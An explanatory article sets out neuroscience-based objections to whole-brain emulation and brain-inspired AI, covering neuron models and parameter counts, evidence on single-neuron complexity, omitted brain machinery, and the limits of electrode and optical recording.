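# Neuroscience-based objections to whole-brain emulation and brain-inspired AI

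## What brain emulation and brain-inspired AI are, and three objections to them

Whole-brain emulation, often called mind uploading in popular writing, is the proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it at some chosen level of detail. In brain-inspired AI, engineers borrow principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Some neuroscientists, philosophers and technologists think the brain is too complex to emulate and too poorly understood to guide AI design any time soon. They argue that brain models are hard to test, the quantities inside a brain are hard to measure, and theories large enough to describe a brain are hard to manage.

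### Neurons, connectomes and parameters

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing on electrical signals. BrainFacts' *Brain Primer* explains that a neuron collects signals through branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own along another extension, the axon. The signal is a spike, a quick rise and fall in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second. Ion channels, tiny pores in the membrane, produce the spike by opening and letting charged atoms through.

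A synapse is the junction between two neurons. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which acts on ion channels in the receiving cell and makes that cell more or less likely to fire. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how neurons and synapses behave, often across many cells at once. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

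A model of a neuron consists of equations and parameters, which are numbers that the equations do not determine and that somebody has to measure or estimate. In one of the simplest models, the integrate-and-fire neuron, the cell adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Its parameters include the leak rate, the threshold, and the strength of each synapse. More detailed models have more parameters. A conductance-based neuron, for instance, has separate parameters for each kind of ion channel in the membrane.

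### Simulation and emulation

The proposal that the critics attack took its standard form in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They described scanning a brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They took the word "emulation" from computing, where one program can reproduce the workings of another machine. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causes of those results.

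They define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain in state x(t) at time t receives input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, update rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This second condition rules out a model that works quite differently inside but whose output function G has been shaped to match the brain's outputs.

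The definition, taken strictly, is probably too demanding for any brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation will then still diverge from the original, but only into behaviour the original might have produced.

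Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field seventeen years on, keep the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. Ask it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, and it will most likely produce a plausible invention. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. The diary model fails because a diary contains far less information than it would take to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it. (Alan Turing made a related point in 1950, when he argued that a machine's replies may give an observer no practical way to work out its program.)

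Several well-funded teams are now building simulations in this sense. In 2026 Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began work on foundation models of human or mouse brains, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). These models are artificial neural networks that learn from large amounts of brain data to predict brain activity. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents one as a "digital twin of human neural activity" that predicts the response to almost any sight or sound. A network can predict a brain's responses without working as the brain does, so a "digital twin" need not be a copy of the brain. The neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault have been debating in print whether such models will help explain the brain at all.

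A model can also qualify as a candidate emulation and still be a poor likeness that predicts badly. Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by listing the properties a model must have to be a candidate, such as accurate wiring, a variety of cell types, and some treatment of learning and neuromodulators. They call an emulation "whole" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

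### What the 2008 roadmap assumes

Sandberg and Bostrom's boldest hypothesis is that nobody needs to understand the whole brain to emulate it. Builders need a database of all the relevant low-level facts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Suppose rhythmic firing across many cells matters for how the brain binds features into a single concept. If the model reproduces the cells and their connections accurately, the rhythm will appear in it, even if nobody knows what the rhythm is for.

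In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), most of the twelve leading neuroscientists suggested that we may never understand the brain completely. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, emulation could succeed even then. They concede that builders need some functional understanding, both to recognise which data are relevant and to know what a correct result would look like.

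A second assumption in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the finer detail stops mattering. An old computer has such a level, so someone can emulate it by reproducing its bits without simulating the electric currents that carry them. A turbulent fluid does not, so forecasting its large swirls requires modelling the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that proof that the brain lacks such a level would show whole-brain emulation to be infeasible.

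The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which the cut-off could fall, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, the consensus was for levels four to six. Level four is a network of spiking neurons, level five adds ion channels and currents, and level six adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The poll reflected only the opinions of people interested enough to attend, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail among the field's central unresolved questions.

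The roadmap also ranks levels of success. An inventory of parts is near the bottom. A model that shows activity typical of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep, ranks higher. An emulation of an individual ranks higher still. Its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it retains most of the original's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside whether such an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person, and the three objections do not depend on the answers.

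### What brain-inspired AI needs instead

The artificial neural network is the best-known product of brain-inspired AI. Its units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, and it learns by changing the weights. Today's language models are networks of this kind, but nobody built them to match a brain's wiring or firing. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than feathers and flapping wings. The Conversation's *Why you’ll never be able to upload your brain to the cloud* similarly compares AI to aeronautics and neuroscience to ornithology, since the first would-be aviators based their designs on birds and later ones stopped doing so.

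Emulating a brain therefore requires an enormous number of facts about that brain but, if the roadmap is right, rather little insight into why it works. An engineer building brain-inspired AI needs a useful principle and can do without most of those facts. Training on a task can supply any numbers the principle leaves open, and they don't have to match the values in any animal. The engineer also judges success differently, by whether the system does its job, so even a principle that is wrong about the brain may be useful.

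### From a living brain to a tested model

An emulation project begins by recording neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or microscopes that detect the glow of a dye or protein when a cell is active. Researchers may also perturb the brain by switching chosen neurons on or off to see what changes elsewhere. In Zanichelli and colleagues' account, these recordings help to set the model's parameters and provide the benchmark that the finished model has to match. The objection about measurement starts here, because every recording method misses some cells, some periods of activity, or most of the chemistry.

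The next stage requires a dead brain, which technicians preserve chemically and cut into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. They image the slices by electron microscopy. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome. Another form of the same objection applies here, because electron microscope images show where the synapses are but reveal little about their receptors and the cells' ion channels, which help to determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a cell fires. Researchers also can't record more activity from a brain once they have sliced it.

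The next stage is fitting the model. Modellers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, take the wiring from the connectome, and adjust the remaining parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the parameters from structure, which leaves many of them undetermined. The objection about manageability applies to this stage because someone has to decide what goes into the model, combine findings that different specialists made at different scales, and keep track of what depends on what.

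Testing is the last stage and the subject of one of the objections. Modellers can compare the model's predictions with neural activity that wasn't used to fit it. They can also connect the model to a simulated body that senses and moves, and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Mismatches should show which data to collect next, making the pipeline a loop. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field has no standard criteria for this stage, and they want tests to cover behaviour and responses to perturbation as well as predictions of neural activity.

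Since 2008, supporters of brain emulation have moved some way towards their critics on whether a scan of the brain's structure is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom named three main capabilities that year: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. They expected the model's parameters to come from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues treat recording activity in living brains as a separate core capability, and call inferring function from structure alone an unsolved challenge.

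### The three objections

One objection is that whole-brain simulations are hard to test. Stiefel and Brooks (2019) argue in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* that efforts to simulate whole mammalian brains typically lack a clear hypothesis, so it is unclear what result would count against them. It is also hard to find out which parts of a large model are responsible for what it does. Scientific American's *Challenges in Simulating a Human Brain*, on the European Human Brain Project, notes that complex behaviour would probably come from many interacting components, and suggests that testing all the combinations probably isn't feasible.

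*The parameters are hard to measure.* A model needs values for a vast number of parameters, many of which differ between individuals and change over time. Modellers have to guess the ones they cannot measure. A critic in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* warns that the result will be "as complex as the biological system, but wrong". Schons, who expects human emulation within decades, agrees that getting the data to set the parameters is the central challenge, ahead of computing power.

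*Hard to manage.* The brain is organised at several levels, from molecules to whole systems. Stiefel and Brooks argue that each level needs its own techniques and perspective, which researchers then struggle to reconcile. The difficulty may also grow as researchers learn more. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding the brain uncovers more to understand. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces the passage.

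The three objections all concern feasibility, and none claims that a computer could not run a brain in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom base that possibility on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything that a physical process can. They add that the thesis, even if true, does not make the computation feasible. Stiefel and Brooks come closest to claiming that emulation is impossible in principle when they call the brain's levels of organisation a "principled obstacle", but the obstacle they describe lies in how people investigate and model those levels. The title of their paper also ends in "yet", which suggests that they don't consider the obstacle permanent.

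Allen argued that neither a detailed understanding of the brain nor a way to duplicate one was likely by 2045, according to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts replied that slow progress and a lot of remaining work do not show that people will miss a particular date, unless someone measures both the rate of progress and the amount of work left.

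## How many quantities a brain model needs

The measurement objection is stronger the more quantities a brain model needs. A model with the simplest neurons needs little beyond the wiring and the strength of each synapse, while one with realistic neurons can need thousands of values for each cell. Critics and supporters of emulation disagree about which kind of model a brain requires.

### From one equation to a thousand values

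The integrate-and-fire neuron has one equation:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I(t)

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is its rate of change. I(t) is the current from the synapses at time t, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far that current moves the voltage. Without input, V returns to its resting value, V_rest, at a rate set by the time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, V_th, the model registers a spike and resets V to V_reset. The cell therefore has five parameters (τ, R, V_rest, V_th and V_reset), and each synapse adds at least one more for its strength.

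Modellers often simplify by giving many synapses the same strength. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) simulated a neuron with 80 excitatory synapses, which push the cell towards firing, and 20 inhibitory ones, which hold it back. Every excitatory synapse had a strength of 5 millivolts and every inhibitory one −5, so the model needed only two values for a hundred synapses. That is fine for a generic neuron, but anyone copying a particular brain would have to find out how the strengths of its synapses differ.

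The integrate-and-fire equation also leaves out how a spike happens. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley supplied that in 1952, from work on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, by giving each kind of ion channel its own current:

C dV/dt = I(t) − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. The labels Na, K and L stand for sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. Each g is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily current would flow if every channel of that kind were open, so it rises with the number of channels in the membrane. Each E is the voltage at which the current through that kind of channel changes direction. The remaining symbols, m, h and n, lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates in the channels: m³h is the share of sodium channels that are open, and n⁴ the share of potassium channels. Each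 gate has an equation of its own, for example

dn/dt = α_n(V)(1 − n) − β_n(V) n

where α_n is the rate at which closed gates open and β_n the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. A spike begins when a rise in voltage opens sodium gates, which raises the voltage further. It ends when h falls and the slower potassium gates open.

The main equation needs seven numbers, and the six rate functions contain about fifteen more. Modellers usually treat the rates as properties of the channel type and reuse them from cell to cell. The conductances are harder to reuse, because cells differ in how many channels of each kind they have.

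A whole neuron doesn't have a single voltage. In a simple cable, a voltage V_0 at one point falls to V_0 e^(−x/λ) at distance x. The length constant λ equals √((d/4) R_M/R_A), where d is the cable's diameter, R_M the resistance of its membrane and R_A the resistance of the fluid inside. Modellers therefore cut the neuron into compartments small enough to have roughly one voltage each. Sandberg and Bostrom give a tenth to a twentieth of λ as the usual guideline, and 10 micrometres or less where a dendrite branches heavily. For compartment j the equation becomes

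C_j dV_j/dt = I_j − Σ_k g_kj p_kj (V_j − E_k) + Σ_i G_ij (V_i − V_j)

The first sum runs over the channel types k, and p_kj is the share of channels that are open. The second runs over the neighbouring compartments i and adds the current flowing in from them through the connecting conductance G_ij. The conductance g now has two labels because each channel type can have a different density in each compartment.

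Suppose a neuron has 10 channel types and 100 compartments, so it needs 10 × 100 = 1,000 channel densities. The table multiplies this by the number of neurons in each of three brains and adds one strength per synapse. The human synapse count is Sandberg and Bostrom's round figure, and the mouse count is about 0.1% of that, based on an estimate they cite.

| Brain | Neurons | Channel densities | Synapse strengths |
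|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 139 million | about 50 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 70 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Human | about 86 billion | 86 trillion | about 1,000 trillion |

Channel densities outnumber synapses in the fly, but in the two mammals there are more than ten synapses for every channel density, so at this level of detail the channels add less than a tenth to the total. With finer compartments, the channel densities would outnumber the synapses in mammals too. Ten channel types in each of about 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one compartment for each synapse, would bring the human figure to around 10^16. Sandberg and Bostrom also count the quantities that change while a model runs, each of which needs a starting value. They reach 10^18 for a model that includes the concentrations of small molecules and 10^19 with proteins. A model that follows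 each molecule separately would have to track 10^25 of them.

Storing the values in a brain model is manageable, at least when each neuron has at most five compartments, but finding out what they are is difficult. Critics sometimes treat the number of values as the obstacle. The Conversation lists what a copy might have to include for each neuron, such as its geometry, its ion pumps and the state of its insulation. It allows "thousands or even millions" of pieces of information per cell and concludes that the total is in the "zetta" range, around 10^21, too large for computers to handle as a whole. But a million values for each of 86 billion neurons is about 10^17, over ten thousand times less. For a mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron and 1 to 2 terabytes in all, assuming at most five compartments per neuron. A current graphics chip has up to 288 gigabytes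 of memory, so four to seven of them could hold the mouse model.

### How much a single neuron computes

The extra values would be unnecessary if real neurons behaved like integrate-and-fire units. Beniaguev and colleagues tested whether they do, using a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. The model has 12 ion channels in every dendritic compartment. They fed it random synaptic input and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. They measured the cell's complexity by the size of the network needed to do this.

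A network with a single hidden unit could imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron, but imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. That network's AUC, the probability that it rates a random moment with a spike above a random moment without one, was 0.991. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a single layer of 128 units did just as well. NMDA receptors are channels that pass current only when neurotransmitter has arrived and the nearby voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, which a plain sum of inputs can't capture.

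According to *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre in Jerusalem (ELSC), the result is equivalent to 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" per cortical neuron. It leaves the question of how much of this capacity the brain uses to future work. The researchers call their measure an upper bound because training may have missed a smaller network that works as well. Performance nearly levels off at four layers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. The networks also imitated a model of a neuron, so any errors in that model carry over to the result.

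The size of the network also does not indicate how many biological quantities to measure. The seven-layer version has 9.2 million trainable numbers, whereas 12 channel densities in each of, say, 500 compartments come to 6,000. The experiment is good evidence that an integrate-and-fire unit is a poor substitute for a pyramidal cell when the timing of each spike matters, but weaker evidence when timing matters less. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found in 2003 that a two-layer network could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but the output predicted in such earlier studies was the average firing rate.

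Recordings from human tissue suggest the same conclusion as the rat model. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues measured voltages inside the dendrites of human cortical neurons, in tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. *Are Human Dendrites Different?* (Fişek and Häusser, 2020) describes these as among the first such recordings. The dendrites produced unusual calcium spikes, which were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew.

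A dendrite like this can compute XOR ("exclusive or"), responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, since two inputs always add up to more than one. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) describes a cell that performs several such operations. The main upper dendrite works as an XOR gate, other branches respond only when inputs coincide, and the cell body fires if any of them delivers enough input. Gidon's team observed the unusual spikes in living tissue but used a computer model to show that the spikes could support XOR.

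Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, asked whether the effect would persist with more natural input. They simulated three human neurons, each with two groups of synapses. When the synapses fired at scattered, random times, either group alone made the cell spike and both together silenced it. When all the synapses in a group fired at once, the effect disappeared. Strong input silences the cell because it holds the dendrite at a high voltage, and a calcium spike that starts from a high voltage is small. With the values they chose, a spike that starts 10 millivolts above the threshold has a current about 43% as strong as one that starts at the threshold. So whether a cell computes XOR depends on the timing of its input as well as on its channels, and nobody has yet shown that a living brain relies on the operation.

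Human neurons may also be more complex than those of the rodents that supply most of the data. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared the species in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in July 2026. They modelled 12 human and 12 rat cells and ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. This time they kept the artificial network at three layers of 128 units and measured how badly it did. In their repository, *FCI neuron TCNs*, they define the score as

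FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9))

A cell scores 0.5 if the network imitates it with an AUC of 0.99, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. The human cells scored significantly higher. The researchers attribute this mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to denser, more nonlinear NMDA receptors. In related modelling that Shapira and colleagues review, a human neuron could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron.

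In the press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, Steigman (2026) announced that human neurons outperform those of "other mammals", but the comparison covered only humans and rats. The shape of dendrites also seems to affect how cells connect. In *Of mice and men* (2025), a computational reconstruction of two cortical layers, human neurons were sparser than mouse neurons but formed more complex networks, and neither the number nor the size of the cells explained the difference. Filling gaps in a human model with rodent values is therefore risky.

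### What a model loses by leaving things out

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, Loeb (2015) makes an argument about the single neuron that is much like Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. He calls a neuron "vastly more complex" than a transistor and expects researchers to keep finding details that electronic neurons lack. Four parts of the brain's machinery that simple models often omit illustrate his point.

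Leaving out neuromodulators would probably harm a brain model more than any other omission. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, cites work showing that these chemicals can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the worm *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. A model without them would have one fixed mode, with no chemical means of moving between states such as sleep and alertness. Including them requires a number for each effect of each chemical. If 200 modulators could each alter 10 channel types, one kind of neuron might need up to 2,000 more values, although most would be zero, since no cell responds to every modulator. Some modulators also drift between cells, so a map of synapses misses part of their route. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release reaches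 20 micrometres.

Loeb can be partly answered on this point. Cells detect most neuromodulators with a family of receptors whose genes researchers can count. Sandberg and Bostrom reported an estimate, based on the receptors that still had no known partner, that about 50 more transmitters remained to be discovered. They allowed for surprises, such as signalling by protons in the worm, but the list of chemicals need not grow indefinitely.

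*Gap junctions* are channels that join two neurons directly, so current passes between them without a neurotransmitter. A model that omits them lacks a fast route by which neighbouring cells can synchronize. The effect of this omission would vary by region, since gap junctions seem fairly rare in mammals but occur in the retina and in parts of the brainstem. Including them adds few parameters but slows a simulation, because the linked cells influence each other continuously.

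Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, send slow waves of calcium through their own networks and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If they mostly manage energy and blood supply, a model could replace them with a steady background. Sandberg and Bostrom expect storage needs to grow at least tenfold if glia process information in fine detail. Computing needs would grow less, because glial signals take seconds while spikes take milliseconds.

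Long-term memory depends on plasticity, the change of synapses with experience. Sandberg and Bostrom write that without it, an emulated person would be "a severely confused mind", unable to form lasting memories. The simplest learning rules need only the current strength of each synapse, while the most detailed track more than 30 substances. The choice matters because each additional variable per synapse adds about 1,000 trillion numbers to a model of a human brain. An emulation that had to run for only a few days could probably omit slower processes, such as the growth of new neurons.

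Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal brain emulation to have neurons with compartments, synapses that grow and disappear, and several interacting neuromodulator systems. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons does not qualify, however accurate its wiring, and they say that no existing model scores highly on all the dimensions they rate. But they call the importance of gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators poorly understood, so their list is a judgment about what will matter.

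### Why the number of unknowns may be smaller

The totals above rest on the assumptions that every value matters and that each is independent of the others. Supporters of emulation have reasons to doubt both.

Much of the molecular detail may average out. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse, but Sandberg and Bostrom point to work suggesting that many of them duplicate a few core functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Molecules also move randomly, and a brain that depended on the exact position of each one could hardly work reliably. But synapses are so small that chance differences in the number of molecules affect what they do, so a model may have to reproduce the statistics of that noise. One experiment showed that stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. This limits how coarse a model can be, but it doesn't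 show that a model must represent the molecules inside each neuron individually.

Neurons of one type may share the same values. Suppose, for illustration, that a human brain had 5,000 types of neuron. Describing each type once, with 1,000 channel densities, would take 5 million numbers instead of 86 trillion. Some models of the fly brain give every neuron the same values. Li and colleagues also reduced the number of values within each cell. They used about twenty fixed values for the membrane, channels and synapses, applied them to all three of their neurons without adjustment, and still obtained XOR.

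Some biological evidence supports sharing values among neurons of the same type. Different types have distinctive patterns of active genes, and for some channels gene activity closely tracks conductance. But gene activity varies between cells of one type, and an average cell may not behave like any real one. Sharing also does little to reduce the number of values needed for synapses. If a person's memories lie in differences between synapses, an emulation of that person has to preserve those differences.

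*A neuron's computation may be simpler than its machinery suggests.* *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018) fitted simplified models to a detailed simulation of a cerebellar granule cell, a small neuron with short dendrites. A model that added up all the inputs in a single layer predicted the cell's voltage with 95% accuracy. This matters for the human total because the neurons that look like deep networks are a minority. Only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cortex, and most of the others are granule cells.

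Simplified equations can also reproduce complicated firing. Sandberg and Bostrom report a comparison in which a two-variable model by Eugene Izhikevich reproduced 21 features of real neurons' firing using 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needed 1,200 operations and reproduced 19. But the simplified model's parameters don't correspond to anything in the membrane, so a modeller has to fit them to recorded activity rather than calculate them from a count of channels. The comparison also left out dendrites, where the pyramidal cell's extra complexity arises.

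### Mandelbaum on what has to be copied

Mandelbaum thinks the lower levels will turn out to matter, and that this undermines the case for emulation. He argues that copying a brain without understanding it looks feasible if only the wiring diagram has to be copied. But drugs can quickly cause sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections, and testosterone, which no connectome records, affects aggression. Differences below the level of the neuron therefore have psychological effects.

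Mandelbaum concludes that a defender of emulation has to choose between two views. The first, which he calls subneural functionalism, is that the mind depends on what the brain's parts do, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. The smaller they are, the more there is to copy, and if emulation requires a molecule-for-molecule duplicate, he considers it hopeless for the foreseeable future. The second view is that consciousness requires biological tissue, in which case no software copy would be conscious, however detailed. He claims only that nobody has ruled out this second view, not that it is true.

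This argument succeeds against relying on the connectome alone. It is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose workshop already favoured levels that include ion channels and the concentrations of small molecules. A drug or hormone that changes behaviour shows that its concentration matters, but not that the position of each molecule does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds, most of which change no faster than from second to second, so including the chemistry that the brain receives from the body would require little extra computation.

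By their figures, going from modeling the brain's electrical activity to modeling local concentrations of small molecules multiplies the number of quantities by a hundred. Mandelbaum is right that each step to a finer level of detail makes emulation harder, but his argument doesn't establish how many steps are necessary.

### How an experiment could find the right level

Sandberg and Bostrom propose to answer the question with a "gold standard" model, built at the highest achievable resolution. Researchers would remove one kind of detail at a time and note when the model's behaviour noticeably changes. Beniaguev and colleagues did this on a small scale when they removed the NMDA receptors from their simulated cell. The method can show which details the model doesn't need, but not whether it lacked something important from the start.

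Finding out how much detail a brain model needs requires comparing models with a real animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy in the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, in which researchers collect the wiring, activity and molecular make-up of the same individuals, then find out which of these a faithful model needs. Researchers could build several models of one animal on the same wiring, one with integrate-and-fire neurons, one with multi-compartment neurons, and one that also includes neuromodulators. They would then switch chosen neurons on or off in the animal and test how well each model predicts the effect, using only interventions that weren't used to fit it. If more detail stopped improving the predictions, and the remaining errors were no larger than the animal's own trial-to-trial variation, the simpler model would be enough for the behaviours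 tested.

Nobody has yet done this for a whole brain. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from one individual are very rare, and their wiring maps often lack the molecular information that the more detailed models would need. Even a clear answer in the fly might not apply to people, since human neurons appear to differ a lot even from rat neurons.

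## What can and cannot be measured in a brain

No instrument can measure everything a brain model needs. An electrode on a single neuron gives the most exact readings, but researchers can use only a few such electrodes at a time. Microscopes can follow a million living neurons at once, but too slowly to detect individual spikes. Mapping every synapse requires dead tissue, and the map still lacks many of the values that determine how the neurons behave.

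### Electrodes

A patch-clamp electrode is a fine glass pipette that an experimenter seals against the membrane of one neuron. It records the small voltage changes that synapses cause as well as full spikes. Experimenters can also hold the membrane at a chosen voltage and measure the current, which gives them the conductances in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. With electrodes on two connected neurons, they can make one fire and measure how strongly the other responds.

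Modellers want these parameters most, but the 2019 review *Optimizing Strategies for Developing Genetically Encoded Voltage Indicators* notes that patch electrodes can record from only a handful of neurons at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues add that in the worm, researchers have to cut through the animal's outer layer and immobilise it, so they can't use the method during natural behaviour.

High-density probes stay outside the cells and pick up the faint voltage changes that spikes cause in the surrounding fluid. The best known is the Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon shank with hundreds of recording sites. According to *Challenges and opportunities for large-scale electrophysiology with Neuropixels probes* (2018), the sites cover about 4 millimetres without gaps. In a mouse, one probe can therefore sample every layer of the cortex and the hippocampus below it. Such probes time each spike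 to within a millisecond.

Software then has to work out which spikes came from which neuron, a task called spike sorting. A neuron that stays silent never appears in the data. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) estimates that up to 90% of the neurons of some types may fire less than once every ten seconds. The recording also reveals little about a cell's chemistry or exact position, which makes it hard to find the same cell later in a connectome.

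Inserting a probe also kills neurons. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) compares devices by their "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. The paper estimates this ratio from the volume of tissue that the probe and its insertion affect. One Neuropixels recording captured 200 neurons and destroyed about 930, giving a butcher number of 4.6. The best device in the comparison scored 1.5, and the stiff arrays implanted in paralysed patients scored between about 190 and 290. Recording nearly every neuron in a region would require a butcher number below 0.05.

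### Recording with light

Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. In calcium imaging, researchers give the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. With one microscope, they can film a whole field of cells without touching any of them and see where each cell is. But calcium takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to clear, so a rapid burst of spikes blurs into one rise, and scanning a large volume takes even longer. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review, describes a method that can film up to a million neurons in the mouse cortex, but only about twice a second. At that rate, a neuron firing five times a second would fire two or three times within each frame.

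Voltage imaging uses a protein whose brightness changes directly with the membrane's voltage. It can show single spikes, but its signal is much weaker than calcium imaging's. In larval zebrafish, a typical voltage indicator changes brightness by about 10%, while calcium indicators often change by more than 50%. The microscope must also take hundreds of images a second, which leaves less time to collect light for each one. These limits reduce the number of neurons that can be recorded. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* (2025) reports that a fast microscope recorded calcium signals from over 14,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex but voltage signals from only a little over 200.

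The largest advance of 2026 came from imaging the brain of a five-day-old zebrafish. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lit the brain one thin layer at a time with a sheet of laser light. They refocused on each layer by moving a mirror weighing about a hundredth of a gram, because moving a heavy lens would have been too slow. Their microscope imaged 30 layers, covering about 85% of the brain's volume, 200.8 times a second. The rest of the brain lay in the shadow of the eyes or behind tissue that scattered the light.

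Although the imaging covered 85% of the volume, it yielded usable recordings from at most about a quarter of the brain's estimated 78,000 neurons. In four fish, software outlined between 17,419 and 25,552 probable neurons, and between 12,935 and 19,039 remained after the team discarded those that passing blood cells had obscured. The team had hoped the indicator would work in every neuron, according to MIT's *High-speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across the brain* (2026), but only about a quarter gave acceptable signals.

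Even so, the recordings contained events that calcium imaging would have missed. After a flash of ultraviolet light, neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area, fired in a sequence lasting about 200 milliseconds, starting at the outer edge and moving inwards. Calcium imaging of a whole fish brain usually takes about one frame a second, so the entire sequence would fit inside a single frame. The new method is still too slow to separate the spikes in the fastest trains. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that this requires 1,000 samples a second, five times the rate Wang and colleagues achieved.

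Neither kind of imaging shows the brain's chemistry. Fluorescent sensors for several transmitters, including glutamate, dopamine and noradrenaline, now work in zebrafish. But the zebrafish brain also contains more than 100 neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators, and Zanichelli and colleagues call building sensors for them an unsolved challenge.

### How much of each brain researchers have recorded

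When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Wang and colleagues' work has not changed that. The table lists some of the largest recordings that distinguish individual neurons.

| Animal and method | Neurons in the brain | Neurons recorded at once | Images per second | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 300 (whole body) | about 150 | 1.7 | half |
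| Larval zebrafish, calcium | 78,000 to 100,000 | over 70,000 | about 1 | 70–80% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 78,000 to 100,000 | up to 19,039 | 200.8 | up to a quarter |
| Mouse, calcium | about 70 million | up to 1 million | about 2 | just over 1% |
| Human, electrodes | about 86 billion | hundreds | not applicable | under 0.000001% |

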